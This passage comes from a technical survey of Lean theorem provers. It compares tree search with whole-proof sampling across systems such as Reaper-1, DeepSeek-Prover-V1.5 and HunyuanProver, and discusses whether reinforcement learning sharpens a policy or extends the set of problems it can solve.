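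| Problems solved in 32 searches | 188 | 191 | 194 | 194 | 195 |

With sixteen times as much search, the model solved only seven more problems. Running more searches can also make up for smaller trees. The final model solved 191 problems with 8 searches of up to 8,192 simulations each, and it solved the same number with 32 searches of up to 1,024 each, which allow half as many simulations in total.

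Other parts of the system mattered more than the size of the search. For each goal, a separate model picks eight facts from mathlib that might be useful. Wang and colleagues tried two rule-based selectors in its place, and the score fell to 185 with one and 165 with the other. Switching off the critic left only the policy's samples, the visit counts and the number of steps taken to guide the search, which then solved just two fewer problems.

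The search trees suggest why a small limit is enough. On the 151 problems that three versions of the model all solved, the median successful search tree had 901 nodes before reinforcement learning and three after it. The median proof now has two tactics, which take up three nodes, so a typical tree contains little besides the proof. For 74 of the 151 problems, the proof is a single tactic, up from 35. In those cases, the search only has to try several tactics and keep one that works.

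These 151 problems are the easier ones, because the model could already solve them before reinforcement learning. The tree sizes also cover only the first successful search for each problem, not any failed searches before it. But across all 244 problems, the median number of tactics Lean ran per problem also fell, from 29,512 to 257, or about eight for each of the 32 searches.

Reaper-1 therefore seldom needs a large search tree on miniF2F. It is still unclear whether it needs a tree at all, because even the smallest setting allows 16,384 simulations per problem.

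### How training changed Reaper-1's proofs

The trees shrank partly because each step now does more. Up to the fourth of the five training stages, the policy mainly learned more direct methods, calling an arithmetic solver early or splitting the problem into cases, and the share of case analysis and induction among its steps rose from 2.1% to 7.3%.

In the fifth stage, the model began to organize proofs around intermediate results. Tactics such as `have`, which introduces a new fact and then proves it, rose from 15.9% to 35.3% of all steps. Direct calls to automated solvers fell from 33% to 22%, but the model had only moved these calls inside longer tactics. The solver `norm_num` appeared 48 times per 100 steps, up from 23.

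Wang and colleagues print two proofs of the same theorem, which states that the sum of the first cubes is the square of the sum of the first numbers:

$$\sum_{k<n} k^3 = \Big(\sum_{k<n} k\Big)^2$$

Both proofs start with induction. The fourth-stage proof then rearranges the algebra dozens of times, begins a second induction and keeps returning to nearly the same expressions. The fifth-stage proof immediately uses the induction hypothesis, rewrites the sum in closed form and finishes by treating even and odd numbers separately. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the statistics.

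When a policy writes `have` and the proof of the new fact as one tactic, it generates several proof steps without receiving the goals in between. Reaper-1 has thus moved some way toward writing whole proofs, which leaves fewer choices to the tree search.

The training objective encourages this, because every tactic counts as one step regardless of its length. Between the fourth and fifth stages, the average proof of the 151 shared problems shrank from 11.2 steps to 5.2, while the number of problems solved rose only from 191 to 195.

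### NanoProof and its short tactics

NanoProof can fit much less work into each tactic than Reaper-1, because Kripner and Straka limit its tactics to 24 tokens, compared with 1,024 for Reaper-1. The billion-parameter network reaches 50.8% on the miniF2F test with 16 searches of up to 512 simulations each. Kripner and Straka also tested it throughout training with several search limits, but never without tree search.

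An experiment by Kripner and Straka shows how a policy can hinder its own search. The program samples six tactics per goal, and a confident policy often produces the same one several times. In a typical run, duplicates reduced the number of distinct tactics at 32% of the goals, sometimes to just one. The researchers therefore limited how often the six samples could begin with the same token. With only 16 simulations, this raised the score on the validation problems by two percentage points. The number of simulations was unchanged, so the gain came from giving the search more distinct tactics.

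A shrinking gap between the policy alone and the policy with search is ambiguous. After training, search may add little because the policy's first choice is usually right, or because the policy keeps proposing the same tactic and leaves no alternatives to search.

### Separate samples against a tree

An earlier experiment comes closest to a matched comparison. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that writes whole proofs. (They are a different team from the one behind BFS-Prover.) They used the model in two ways. In the first, it writes many separate proofs and Lean checks each one. In the second, a tree search called RMaxTS reuses the correct parts of failed proofs:

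1. The model writes a complete proof, and Lean finds the first error.
2. The program discards everything from the error onward and adds each remaining tactic to the tree as a node.
3. It selects a node anywhere in the tree, not only at the end of a branch.
4. The model continues the proof from there, with Lean's current goals inserted as a comment.
5. The correct part of the continuation joins the tree, and the program selects another node.

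The search uses rewards instead of a critic. An attempt earns 1 if it adds at least one new node to the tree and 0 if it doesn't, so the search favors regions where the model still produces new nodes. Older rewards gradually lose weight because a region that was once productive may be exhausted.

The table gives the results on the miniF2F test problems. Both methods had the same number of generations per problem, where a generation is one whole proof or one continuation. "RL" refers to the last training stage, which used GRPO.

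| Generations per problem | Before RL, separate samples | Before RL, tree | After RL, separate samples | After RL, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 53.3% | 53.5% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 55.8% | 56.3% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 57.4% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.7% |

With 3,200 generations, tree search made no measurable difference. With 102,400, it solved four more problems before RL and six more after. The difference of two problems is too small to show that RL made tree search more useful, but there is no sign that RL made it less useful.

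At the largest budget, RL raised the score of separate samples by 2.8 points, while adding tree search to the model before RL raised it by 1.6. Training therefore closed 175% of the gap between sampling and search. This share can exceed 100% even though the trained model still gains from the tree, because it compares the new policy with the old model's search. GRPO trained the model on its own separately sampled proofs, not on proofs from the tree, so this is evidence that training can match a search's results without imitating the search.

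On ProofNet's undergraduate problems, the trained model scored about the same with and without tree search at 3,200 generations. At 25,600 generations, it scored 25.3% with tree search and 22.6% without, a difference of about ten problems. Seven of those were in the validation half, which Xin and colleagues had used in training. On the test half, tree search added three solved problems for the model after RL and four for the model before RL.

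Tree search gives the model Lean's current goals, and some of its advantage comes from this information rather than from choosing branches. Removing the goals from the prompt lowered the trained model's score with tree search from 62.7% to 61.1% at the largest budget, leaving it two problems ahead of separate samples. Removing the reward for new nodes had the same effect.

The comparison matches the two methods only on the number of generations. A continuation may need fewer new tokens than a whole proof, but the model has to process a longer prompt and Lean has to check the earlier tactics again. Xin and colleagues don't report the total computation each method uses.

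### The same search with better guidance

In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing which goal to expand. Plain best-first search ranks goals by the average log-probability of the tactics that led to them. The alternative ranks them with a critic trained on pairs of goals. The critic learns to score a goal near the end of a proof above one near its beginning, and a goal on the proof's path above a sibling that did not lead to a proof.

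Each search could expand up to 600 goals, with 32 tactics per goal. In the mixed condition, half of the searches used the critic and the other half were ordinary best-first searches. The scores are for the miniF2F test problems.

| Searches per problem | Best-first only | Half with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

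Raising the number of best-first searches from 64 to 256 added only 0.2 points, and sixteen mixed searches did better than 256 best-first ones. On the validation problems, the mixture had less of an advantage at small budgets (61.3% against 61.4% with four searches), but it led by 4.5 points with 256.

The budgets match in searches and expansions but leave out the compute used to run the critic. Some of the benefit may also come from variety, because searches guided by different rankings explore different parts of the tree. A test with only critic-guided searches would help separate these effects.

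Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *HunyuanProver*, ran similar tests on successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter policy. The version numbers roughly match the number of rounds of expert iteration, so the tests show whether guidance becomes less valuable as the policy improves. They used the policy's own confidence as a baseline and trained two critics, one to estimate how many steps remain and the other to estimate whether the current goal will lead to a proof. They used the second critic with Monte Carlo tree search, so its results reflect changes in both the critic and the search method.

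| Version of the policy | Best-first, policy's confidence | Best-first, steps remaining | Monte Carlo, chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 61.1% | Not tested | 62.3% |
| 14 | 62.7% | 65.6% | 66.4% |
| 16 | 64.8% | 68.4% | Not tested |

The critic that counts steps helped version 14 solve seven more problems and version 16 solve nine more, so the better policy still benefited from guidance. With the critic, version 14 solved slightly more problems than version 16 did without one. Li and colleagues allowed version 16 600 searches of 400 expansions with eight tactics each, both with and without the critic, again without counting the critic's computation. The critic may also have improved between versions, in which case the comparison understates how much the better policy took over from the search.

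### Learning to look one step ahead

A policy can also learn part of a search directly. Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained an existing prover called ReProver on the immediate result of each tactic. At every goal in a set of human proofs, the model proposed eight tactics and Lean tried them all. A rejected tactic earned nothing. A valid one earned

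$$r = 2\ln\left(1+e^{x/2}\right)$$

where x is the number of goals before the tactic minus the number after it. Closing one goal earns 1.95, leaving the number unchanged earns 1.39, and turning one goal into two earns 0.95.

After training, the share of valid tactics among the model's top eight proposals rose from 41% to 51%, and the share of goals with no valid proposal fell from 12.7% to 7.4%. But with the same best-first search and a ten-minute limit, the solve rate on held-out mathlib theorems rose only from 52.8% to 53.2%. The trained model proved theorems in up to 20% less time.

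The policy had learned to avoid errors that Lean would have caught anyway, so it saved the search some work but added few new routes to a proof. It missed only one of the theorems that ReProver had proved in a single step, but more of those with longer proofs. Rajaee and colleagues think looking more than one step ahead during training could help.

The reward may be part of the problem. In the example n + k ≤ m + k, `induction k` replaces one goal with two and receives a reward of 0.95, while the useless `rw add_comm` receives 1.39. Only a longer look-ahead would show that the induction leads to a proof.

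### Why search might become unnecessary

If training makes the policy's first choice right more often, the alternatives that a search tries matter less. Reaper-1's small trees and the small effect of its critic are both consistent with this explanation.

Provers without tree search now do well too. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover writes whole proofs and solves 76.6% of the miniF2F test problems at pass@32. Reaper-1, which is the same size and runs a tree search in each of its 32 attempts, scores 3.3 percentage points higher. Goedel-Prover-V2, with 8 billion parameters and no tree search, scores 84.6%. But Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 write long chains of reasoning before the proof, so they may have replaced the tree with another kind of search.

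Even provers that still use tree search may not need a sophisticated method. The BFS-Prover paper argues that simple best-first search can outperform Monte Carlo search when the policy is a large pretrained model and there is no critic. Kripner and Straka leave open whether this also holds for provers like theirs, which have a trained critic and search separate goals independently. They also leave open whether small models with classical search can compete with large language models at equal compute.

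### Why long proofs might still need it

Even a very good policy's errors add up over a long proof, as in the ten-step example. If each step is right with probability p, the policy alone finishes half of its proofs at a length of

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}$$

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the policy alone has about a 50% chance of completing a 14-step proof when p = 0.95 and a 69-step proof when p = 0.99. In this model, training removes the need for search on short proofs but not on longer ones. Search would therefore seem unnecessary on a benchmark of short proofs, while a benchmark with longer proofs could still show a large gap between the policy alone and the policy with search.

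Published figures on proof length partly support this. The proofs that InternLM2.5-StepProver found during expert iteration averaged 1.66 tactics with best-first search and 4.44 with its critic. Li and colleagues also saw more long proofs with their step-counting critic. Guidance evidently helps a search go deeper.

But a long proof may simply be a clumsy one. HunyuanProver's critic led to longer proofs even for some of the easiest theorems. Kripner and Straka's program removes unnecessary tactics from NanoProof's proofs, and in a typical run it was able to shorten 59% of those with more than one tactic. One proof of the identity

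$$x^2+49=(x+7i)(x-7i)$$

shrank from 30 tactics to three. If the search is what made the proof long, the length says little about how much search the theorem needs. Wu and colleagues count only the shortest proof they found for each problem, which reduces this distortion but can't remove it.

Wu and colleagues report that CPU time rises with proof length on average, but even some of the shortest proofs took a lot of searching. A single tactic with the right arguments may be much harder to produce than ten routine simplifications.

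The amount of computation is therefore a better guide to difficulty. In Reaper-1's successful searches after training, three-quarters of the 151 shared problems had trees of at most seven nodes, but the average was 119, so the remaining quarter accounted for at least 95% of all the nodes. Training had removed most of the search for typical problems, but a minority still needed it. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's results suggest the same, because tree search did better than separate samples only at large budgets, after separate samples had already solved the easier problems.

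Wu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in training. Their system spent about 21,400 CPU-days on a large collection of translated problems, but only 1.5% of that time went to the 17% of problems it proved or disproved. It spent about 34 minutes on each solved problem and over seven hours on each unsolved one. Some of the unsolved problems may need more search, but others may need an idea that the policy never proposes, which more search would not find.

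### What makes the comparisons hard to interpret

Running many samples in parallel is itself a search, even though the attempts share no information. If the model writes a proof only once in 100,000 attempts, 102,400 samples still have about a 64% chance of including it. The 60.2% that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 reached without a tree is therefore far above what its policy proves in one attempt. The 2.5-point gap measures the benefit of organizing the attempts into a tree, and is little evidence of how much making many attempts helps.

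A step-by-step policy can work without search in two ways. It can write the whole proof without seeing any intermediate goals, or it can write one tactic at a time, reading the resulting goals after each one but never going back. Tree search usually adds both the feedback and the ability to go back, so comparing it only with whole-proof generation would credit the search with whatever the policy gains from reading Lean's output.

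Counting simulations or generations leaves out other computation. Fewer calls to Lean can take more time if the tactics are slower to run, as happened with Reaper-1. The effect was largest after the fourth of its five training stages, when Lean ran for a total of 1,067 hours on the test problems, although it ran fewer tactics than before reinforcement learning. A critic adds its own computation, and a whole-proof model may use thousands of tokens where a step-by-step model uses a few dozen.

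Only problems that the policy fails to solve alone but can solve with search contribute to the gap between the two, so a benchmark with few or no such problems can hide it. On miniF2F each problem is worth 0.4 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points amounts to only a few theorems. Wang and colleagues also tested Reaper-1 on the harder PutnamBench, where it solved 21 of 660 problems, but they varied the size of the search only on miniF2F.

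### The missing experiment

A clean measurement would take several checkpoints from one run of expert iteration and test each of them in four ways:

1. The policy writes whole proofs without seeing any intermediate goals.
2. It writes one tactic at a time, sees the resulting goals and starts over when it gets stuck.
3. It works with a tree whose branches the program selects at random.
4. It works with the full search, including the critic.

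Comparing the first two would show the value of Lean's feedback, the next pair the value of backtracking, and the last pair the value of good guidance. *Compile to Compress* describes a version of the random tree, used as the starting point for training a critic. The first program searches over revisions of failed proofs and treats all drafts as equally promising, while later ones choose drafts by the critic's scores.

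All four methods should have the same total budget, counting the policy, the critic and Lean's running time. The budgets should range from a single attempt to thousands, because tree search may be useless at one budget and helpful at another. The problems should be new to the model. Researchers should group them by how much search the earliest checkpoint needs to solve them, since proof length is an unreliable measure of difficulty, and put the problems it cannot solve in a separate group. They should also repeat every run with Lean's searching tactics disabled.

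If the policy is making search unnecessary, the results of the second and fourth methods should converge as training continues, even on the hardest groups. If search remains useful for difficult proofs, the gap between the two methods should shrink on the easy groups and appear on harder groups that no method could solve before.

Testing Reaper-1 with 32 full searches per problem takes about three hours on 32 A100s, or 96 A100-hours, plus 800 CPU cores for Lean. Testing three checkpoints in four ways, with the same number of searches each time, would take about 48 A100-days, less than the 60 used for Reaper-1's reinforcement learning.

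## Whether training adds proofs or only makes known ones likelier

When a policy proves more theorems after training, training may have raised the probability of proofs that the old policy could already find with enough samples. Researchers call this sharpening, because it concentrates the policy's probability on fewer outputs. Or training may have enabled the policy to prove statements that the old policy could not. If expert iteration only sharpens, it reduces the search needed to find proofs but never yields a theorem that a large enough search with the old policy would have missed.

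A language model gives every possible proof some probability, however small, so saying that it could not prove a theorem is meaningful only for a stated search budget. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even uniformly random tokens would form a correct solution. The practical question is whether training brings proofs within a feasible budget.

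Pass@k at small and large k can tell the two effects apart. Suppose a policy proves half of the problems in a benchmark with probability 5% per attempt and the other half with probability 0.001%:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.5% | 50.3% |
| Sharpening: the easier half rises to 50% | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Wider reach: the harder half rises to 1% | 3.0% | 99.7% |

Sharpening, which makes known proofs more likely, produces a large gain at pass@1 that disappears as k grows. Adding new proofs may barely raise pass@1 and may improve results only at large k. If sharpening also makes rare proofs rarer, the old policy's pass@k will overtake the new one's at some value of k.

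### Eight rounds on mathlib

Polu and colleagues tested their models with 1, 8 and 64 attempts per statement. The scores below are for validation statements. The wider curriculum adds synthetic inequalities and 327 exercises that the researchers formalized by hand, mostly from two problem-solving textbooks.

| Statements and model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, first model | 56.3% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
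| Mathlib, after eight rounds | 62.6% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| miniF2F, first model | 28.5% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| miniF2F, after eight rounds on mathlib | 31.3% | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| miniF2F, after eight rounds on the wider curriculum | 33.6% | 41.2% | 47.3% |

On mathlib, the gain from training shrinks from 6.3 points at pass@1 to 4.4 at pass@8 and 3.8 at pass@64, but the first model also leaves fewer statements unproved as k grows. Training removed a nearly constant share of those failures: 14% at pass@1, 13% at pass@8 and 14% at pass@64. Pure sharpening, which only makes known proofs likelier, would have brought that share close to zero at large k.

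The table also shows that eight rounds of training helped less than an eightfold increase in search. The first model proves 66.3% of the mathlib statements with eight searches, while the final model proves 62.6% with one. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, the first model needs about four searches to match one by the final model, and about 40 to match eight. By this rough estimate, training was equivalent to a four- or fivefold increase in search, and it helped as much at the larger budget as at the smaller one.

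On miniF2F, the gain from training on mathlib stays between 2.8 and 2.9 points at all three budgets. With the wider curriculum, the gain grows from 5.1 to 6.1 points as the budget increases, although on the test half it shrinks from 3.7 to 3.0. Changes of this size amount to two or three problems. The model with the wider curriculum proved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad that the other models did not, but one of them is a much weaker version of the original.

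Each attempt is again a full tree search, and training changed the critic too, so the scores say nothing direct about the raw policy.

### The hardest grade of inequalities

Stronger evidence that training adds proofs comes from statements whose difficulty Polu and colleagues could control. They wrote a program that composes well-known inequalities, such as the one between arithmetic and geometric means, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and Hölder's inequality. One setting, from 0 to 6, controls how deeply the program nests the inequalities, and another, from 0 to 7, controls how complicated the expressions inside them are. They generated 100 statements for each combination of settings, which gave 800 at each depth and 5,600 in all.

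None of these statements came with a proof, so the researchers started the process with proofs of 100 other inequalities of depth 1. They then ran the usual loop, with one search per statement in every round, alongside one that searched without retraining. Depth affected difficulty most. The loop with retraining proved six statements of depth 6, while the loop without it proved none.

Polu and colleagues conclude that the deepest inequalities were completely out of reach of more sampling. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from six statements out of 800. If the loop ran for eight rounds, as the one on mathlib did, the first model had only about eight searches for each statement. If it had a 5% chance of proving a statement in each search, it would fail in all eight two times in three. The experiment shows that retraining reached these proofs sooner, but a few hundred searches per statement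 with the first model might have found some of them.

### Why GRPO neglects rare proofs

The clearest demonstration of sharpening in Lean comes from a method other than expert iteration. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of proofs for each statement. A proof has reward 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

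The result Aᵢ is the proof's advantage. Training makes proofs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one proof in a group of 32 is correct, its advantage is about 5.6, and that of each failure is about −0.18. If 16 are correct, each correct proof has an advantage of 1 and each failure has −1. If all 32 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the statement. GRPO also limits each update, so a correct proof stops contributing once its probability has grown by a set factor.

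*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) applied GRPO to the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that preceded the model's own reinforcement learning. The training set was about 9,600 statements that earlier provers had shown to be solvable, and the test set was 200 others. GRPO substantially raised scores across the range from pass@1 to pass@16, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the model it started from.

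He and colleagues explain this by examining which proofs affect pass@N at different values of N. Suppose an update makes correct proofs 1.2 times as likely. For a statement that the policy proves with probability p = 1/2 per attempt, pass@1 rises by ten points and pass@512 stays at practically 100%. For a statement with p = 1/512, pass@1 rises by only 0.04 points, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. To improve pass@N, training must therefore make proofs with probability around 1/N more likely.

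GRPO rarely made unlikely correct proofs likelier. For the first 800 training problems, He et al. ranked the samples in each group by their original probability and checked which correct ones had become likelier. Those near the top of the ranking usually had, but those near the bottom almost never did. The objective itself has no such bias, since a rare proof needs very little added probability to grow by the same factor. He et al. therefore suspect the optimizer, which uses the objective to update the network's weights. They found the same bias in a toy problem with 128 possible actions.

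Their main correction, the unlikeliness reward, pays less for proofs that the policy already favors:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

Here Rᵢ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, and the most likely proof has rank 0. In a group of 32, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it was the most likely sample and 0.99 if it was the least likely. Wrong proofs get 0 whatever their rank. The researchers also found that several updates on the same batch help. The first update pushes the likely proofs to their limit, so later updates act mainly on the rare ones.

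In one pass through the 9,600 statements, with 32 attempts at each, the unchanged model proved 7,707. The model trained with ordinary GRPO proved 7,860, and the one trained with the corrected version and two updates per batch proved 8,065. Each statement was new to the model when it was attempted, so these gains came from training on other statements.

He and colleagues then trained on a larger set of 11,000 theorems:

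| Model | miniF2F test, pass@32 | miniF2F test, pass@128 | Held-out statements, pass@32 | Held-out statements, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 49.2% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek's own GRPO training | 49.2% | 51.2% | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Corrected GRPO | 48.8% | 50.6% | 84.3% | 88.8% |

The corrected version keeps a lead over the starting model at pass@128 on both sets, but DeepSeek's model, which was trained with GRPO and without the correction, does too. On miniF2F, DeepSeek's model still led its predecessor by 2.8 points at 102,400 samples per problem. GRPO therefore does not always make a prover lose its rare proofs. DeepSeek's training statements are not public, so He and colleagues assembled their own, and they also used a lower learning rate. Either difference could explain why their first run did worse.

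Keeping only one proof per statement, as Goedel-Prover does, partly protects expert iteration against this bias, but a random choice among several correct proofs still favors the common ones. Dang and colleagues, whose work He and colleagues cite, found that pass@N fell during expert iteration as the model's outputs became less varied. Averaging the final weights with those of an early checkpoint made the drop smaller.

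### Reasoning models outside Lean

Yue and colleagues found sharpening outside theorem proving. They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with rewards that a program could check. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem.

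In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. A trained model could solve almost no problems that the original could not. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as those it tended to write itself, although they tested this on only two competition problems.

The original models may have guessed some answers, since these benchmarks check only the final answer and a wrong argument can end in the right number. To check, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a solution has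 to pass every test.

Loss of variety explains part of the decline. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the original's, but it still scored below the original at large k. Training with 32 samples per problem instead of eight helped slightly. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score at every k. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

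Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) reply in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the limit comes from the choice of training problems. If the model never solves a problem, every sample has zero advantage, so ordinary GRPO can't learn from the problems that would extend what the model can solve. In each of three rounds, they made 256 attempts at every problem to measure its difficulty for the current model. They then trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, 10 that it had solved only after many attempts and 10 that it hadn't solved at all. After that, they continued GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

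Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings, because training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation. It also shows that little outside help was necessary, about 60 worked solutions over the three rounds. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve.

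### Narrow policies and outside help in recent provers

Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, found that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning, proved 38 of the 244 miniF2F test problems with 16 samples per problem and 42 with either 32 or 64. For almost half of the problems, all 64 attempts began with the same tactic. Burton then forced the attempts to begin in different ways, mostly with 14 common tactics such as `intro`, `norm_num` and `nlinarith`. With 16 samples, the model proved 55 problems, and the average gain over three repetitions was 12. In most of the new proofs, the model had to write real steps after the supplied opening, so Lean's automation alone does not account for the gain.

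Other provers routinely solve 15 of the 17 additional problems. The policy could complete these proofs but had almost stopped starting them, as expected under sharpening. A search program that requires different first tactics can recover them.

Burton also reports that the base model proved nothing, and concludes that reinforcement learning both created the ability to prove theorems and narrowed it. The evidence for this is weak. The base model's developers got it to prove 29.7% of problems with 128 samples by putting three example proofs in the prompt. After supervised training, but before reinforcement learning, the model already proved 47.1% at pass@32 in He and colleagues' tests. Burton's scores for the final model are also far below those in other tests, so the plateau at 42 problems, which comes from a single run, may partly reflect the setup.

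Other researchers try to help provers learn from their failures. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards finished proofs and also assigns credit to individual tactics based on Lean's check of each one. In principle, this lets a group of failed proofs still guide training. On miniF2F, the method raised an existing prover's pass@32 from 55.9% to 57.1%, a small gain given that repeated runs of the new version varied by 0.8 points.

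*Distilling LLM Feedback for Lean Theorem Proving* (Narozniak, Biau and colleagues, 2026) uses written feedback to train a prover. The prover attempts a theorem, and Claude Opus 4.6, a general language model from Anthropic, comments on the attempt and on Lean's errors. A copy of the prover, given these comments, assigns new probabilities to every token of the attempt. The prover then trains to match those probabilities without seeing the comments. In one example, the prover wrote the symbol π where the copy gave the name `Real` a 98% probability.

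At equal pass@1, this method scored higher than GRPO at larger k and kept the prover's outputs more varied. Using GRPO afterward worked best. Qwen3.5-9B then reached 75% pass@1 on held-out Lean Workbook statements, compared with 59% for GRPO alone. As in Cai and colleagues' experiment, part of the gain may come from a stronger model's knowledge.

### How reweighting can reach new proofs

A single round of expert iteration trains only on proofs that the current system has found, so it can only make proofs that were already possible more likely. Over many rounds, the system can still come to find long proofs that were once too unlikely to find, because a long proof's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and those steps also occur in shorter proofs.

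Suppose that proving an inequality with six nested layers takes one correct step per layer, and that the policy finds each step with probability 20%. The policy proves a one-layer inequality once in five attempts but the six-layer one only once in 15,625. If training on proofs with one or two layers raises the probability of each step to 50%, the six-layer proof succeeds once in 64 attempts. Making each step 2.5 times as likely makes the whole proof about 244 times as likely, even though the policy was never trained on a six-layer proof.

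By the next round, a search with a modest budget finds some six-layer proofs, which then become training data. On the one-layer inequalities, the same training would look as if it only made known proofs likelier, because the old policy already solved them within a few attempts. Whether training seems to add proofs therefore depends on the difficulty of the test problems and the largest k tested. Polu and colleagues' results on their six deepest inequalities fit this account, and so does the nearly constant share of failures that their training removed.

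This mechanism needs statements of every intermediate difficulty. Polu and colleagues formalized 327 exercises by hand, but their models proved only 100 of them. The researchers suspect that the gaps in difficulty were too wide. Self-play tries to fill such gaps automatically by having one model invent statements and another prove them. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) represent theorems as a graph and make assumptions about what a trained prover can do. They show that, under these assumptions, if the graph is well connected, a random walk that proposes new theorems is enough for the set of proved theorems to grow exponentially.

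The model that invents statements tends to drift toward artificially complicated ones that don't help the prover. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) have the language model also score each invented statement for how natural it is and how closely it relates to an unsolved target. In Lean, their system took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which their best ordinary reinforcement learning would have stalled, according to a fitted curve. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more problems than one with 671 billion did with four attempts at each problem. This comparison favors the smaller model because its total builds up over many rounds, but passing the fitted ceiling is good evidence that new statements can improve a prover more than further training on the old ones.

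The policy remains unable to find a proof if the proof depends on a step that the policy practically never proposes in any statement it can solve. Reweighting cannot help, because the step never enters the training data. The step has to come from a human proof, a stronger model, or another theorem where it is easier to find.

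## Search in written reasoning and inside the network

Expert iteration usually keeps the finished proof and drops the failed branches, so the resulting training data has no examples of trying an idea and abandoning it. A model can hardly learn to search in its written reasoning from such data, because that search consists of trying ideas and abandoning the ones that fail.

### Training on a search with its mistakes

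In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the text of whole searches, errors included. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. From 74, 24, 36 and 44, for example, one can reach 18 with 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A search log for the same problem lists five possible first moves, including 74 − 44 = 30, then returns to that move and lists continuations from 24, 36 and 30. One of these, 36 − 24 = 12, leaves 30 and 12, from which 30 − 12 = 18 would reach the target, but the search turns to the other four branches before trying that subtraction.

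With four numbers there are 24 possible first moves (six pairs and four operations), then 12, then 4, which makes 1,152 sequences. A model trained only on clean solutions must commit to one of the 24 before it has tried anything, and its training data contains no examples of recovering from a bad choice. A model trained on search logs can write a move, look at the remaining numbers and return to an earlier position. Each step is easy, and the text records what the model has already tried.

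Gandhi and colleagues trained two networks of 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 problems. The network trained on the best solution to each problem solved 25.7% of new problems. The network trained on logs from 12 simple search programs solved 51.3%, although only 57% of those logs reached a solution.

Some of that lead comes from extra attempts. Gandhi and colleagues count a log as correct if the right path occurs anywhere in it, so one log can hold dozens of tries, compared with one for a clean solution. A fairer comparison would sample clean solutions until they total as many tokens as the log, and check each one.

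The result seems to contradict HyperTree Proof Search, where copying the search's own choices was the worst way to train the policy on Metamath, but the training data differed. HyperTree Proof Search used separate goal-tactic pairs, whereas a log records events in order, including the bad move, its failure and the return to another branch. A model can learn from that sequence when to abandon a move as well as when to try it.

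The network also had to predict which numbers remained after each move, while a search program computes them exactly. It made about two arithmetic errors per log and solved slightly fewer problems than the 12 programs did on average. Having to predict results is a far more serious handicap in Lean, where a model that searches in text must predict which goals a tactic such as `induction k` or `simp` would leave.

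Gandhi and colleagues then applied expert iteration to the logs. In each round, the network searched for solutions to training problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the original network on 100,000 successful logs, including their dead ends. After three rounds, the network solved about five percentage points more of the held-out problems and visited fewer positions to reach a solution. A reinforcement learning method with a critic gained about six points. The improved networks also solved around 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 programs whose searches they had copied could solve. Showing that the later rounds expanded the set of problems the network could solve would also require giving the original network many attempts at those problems.

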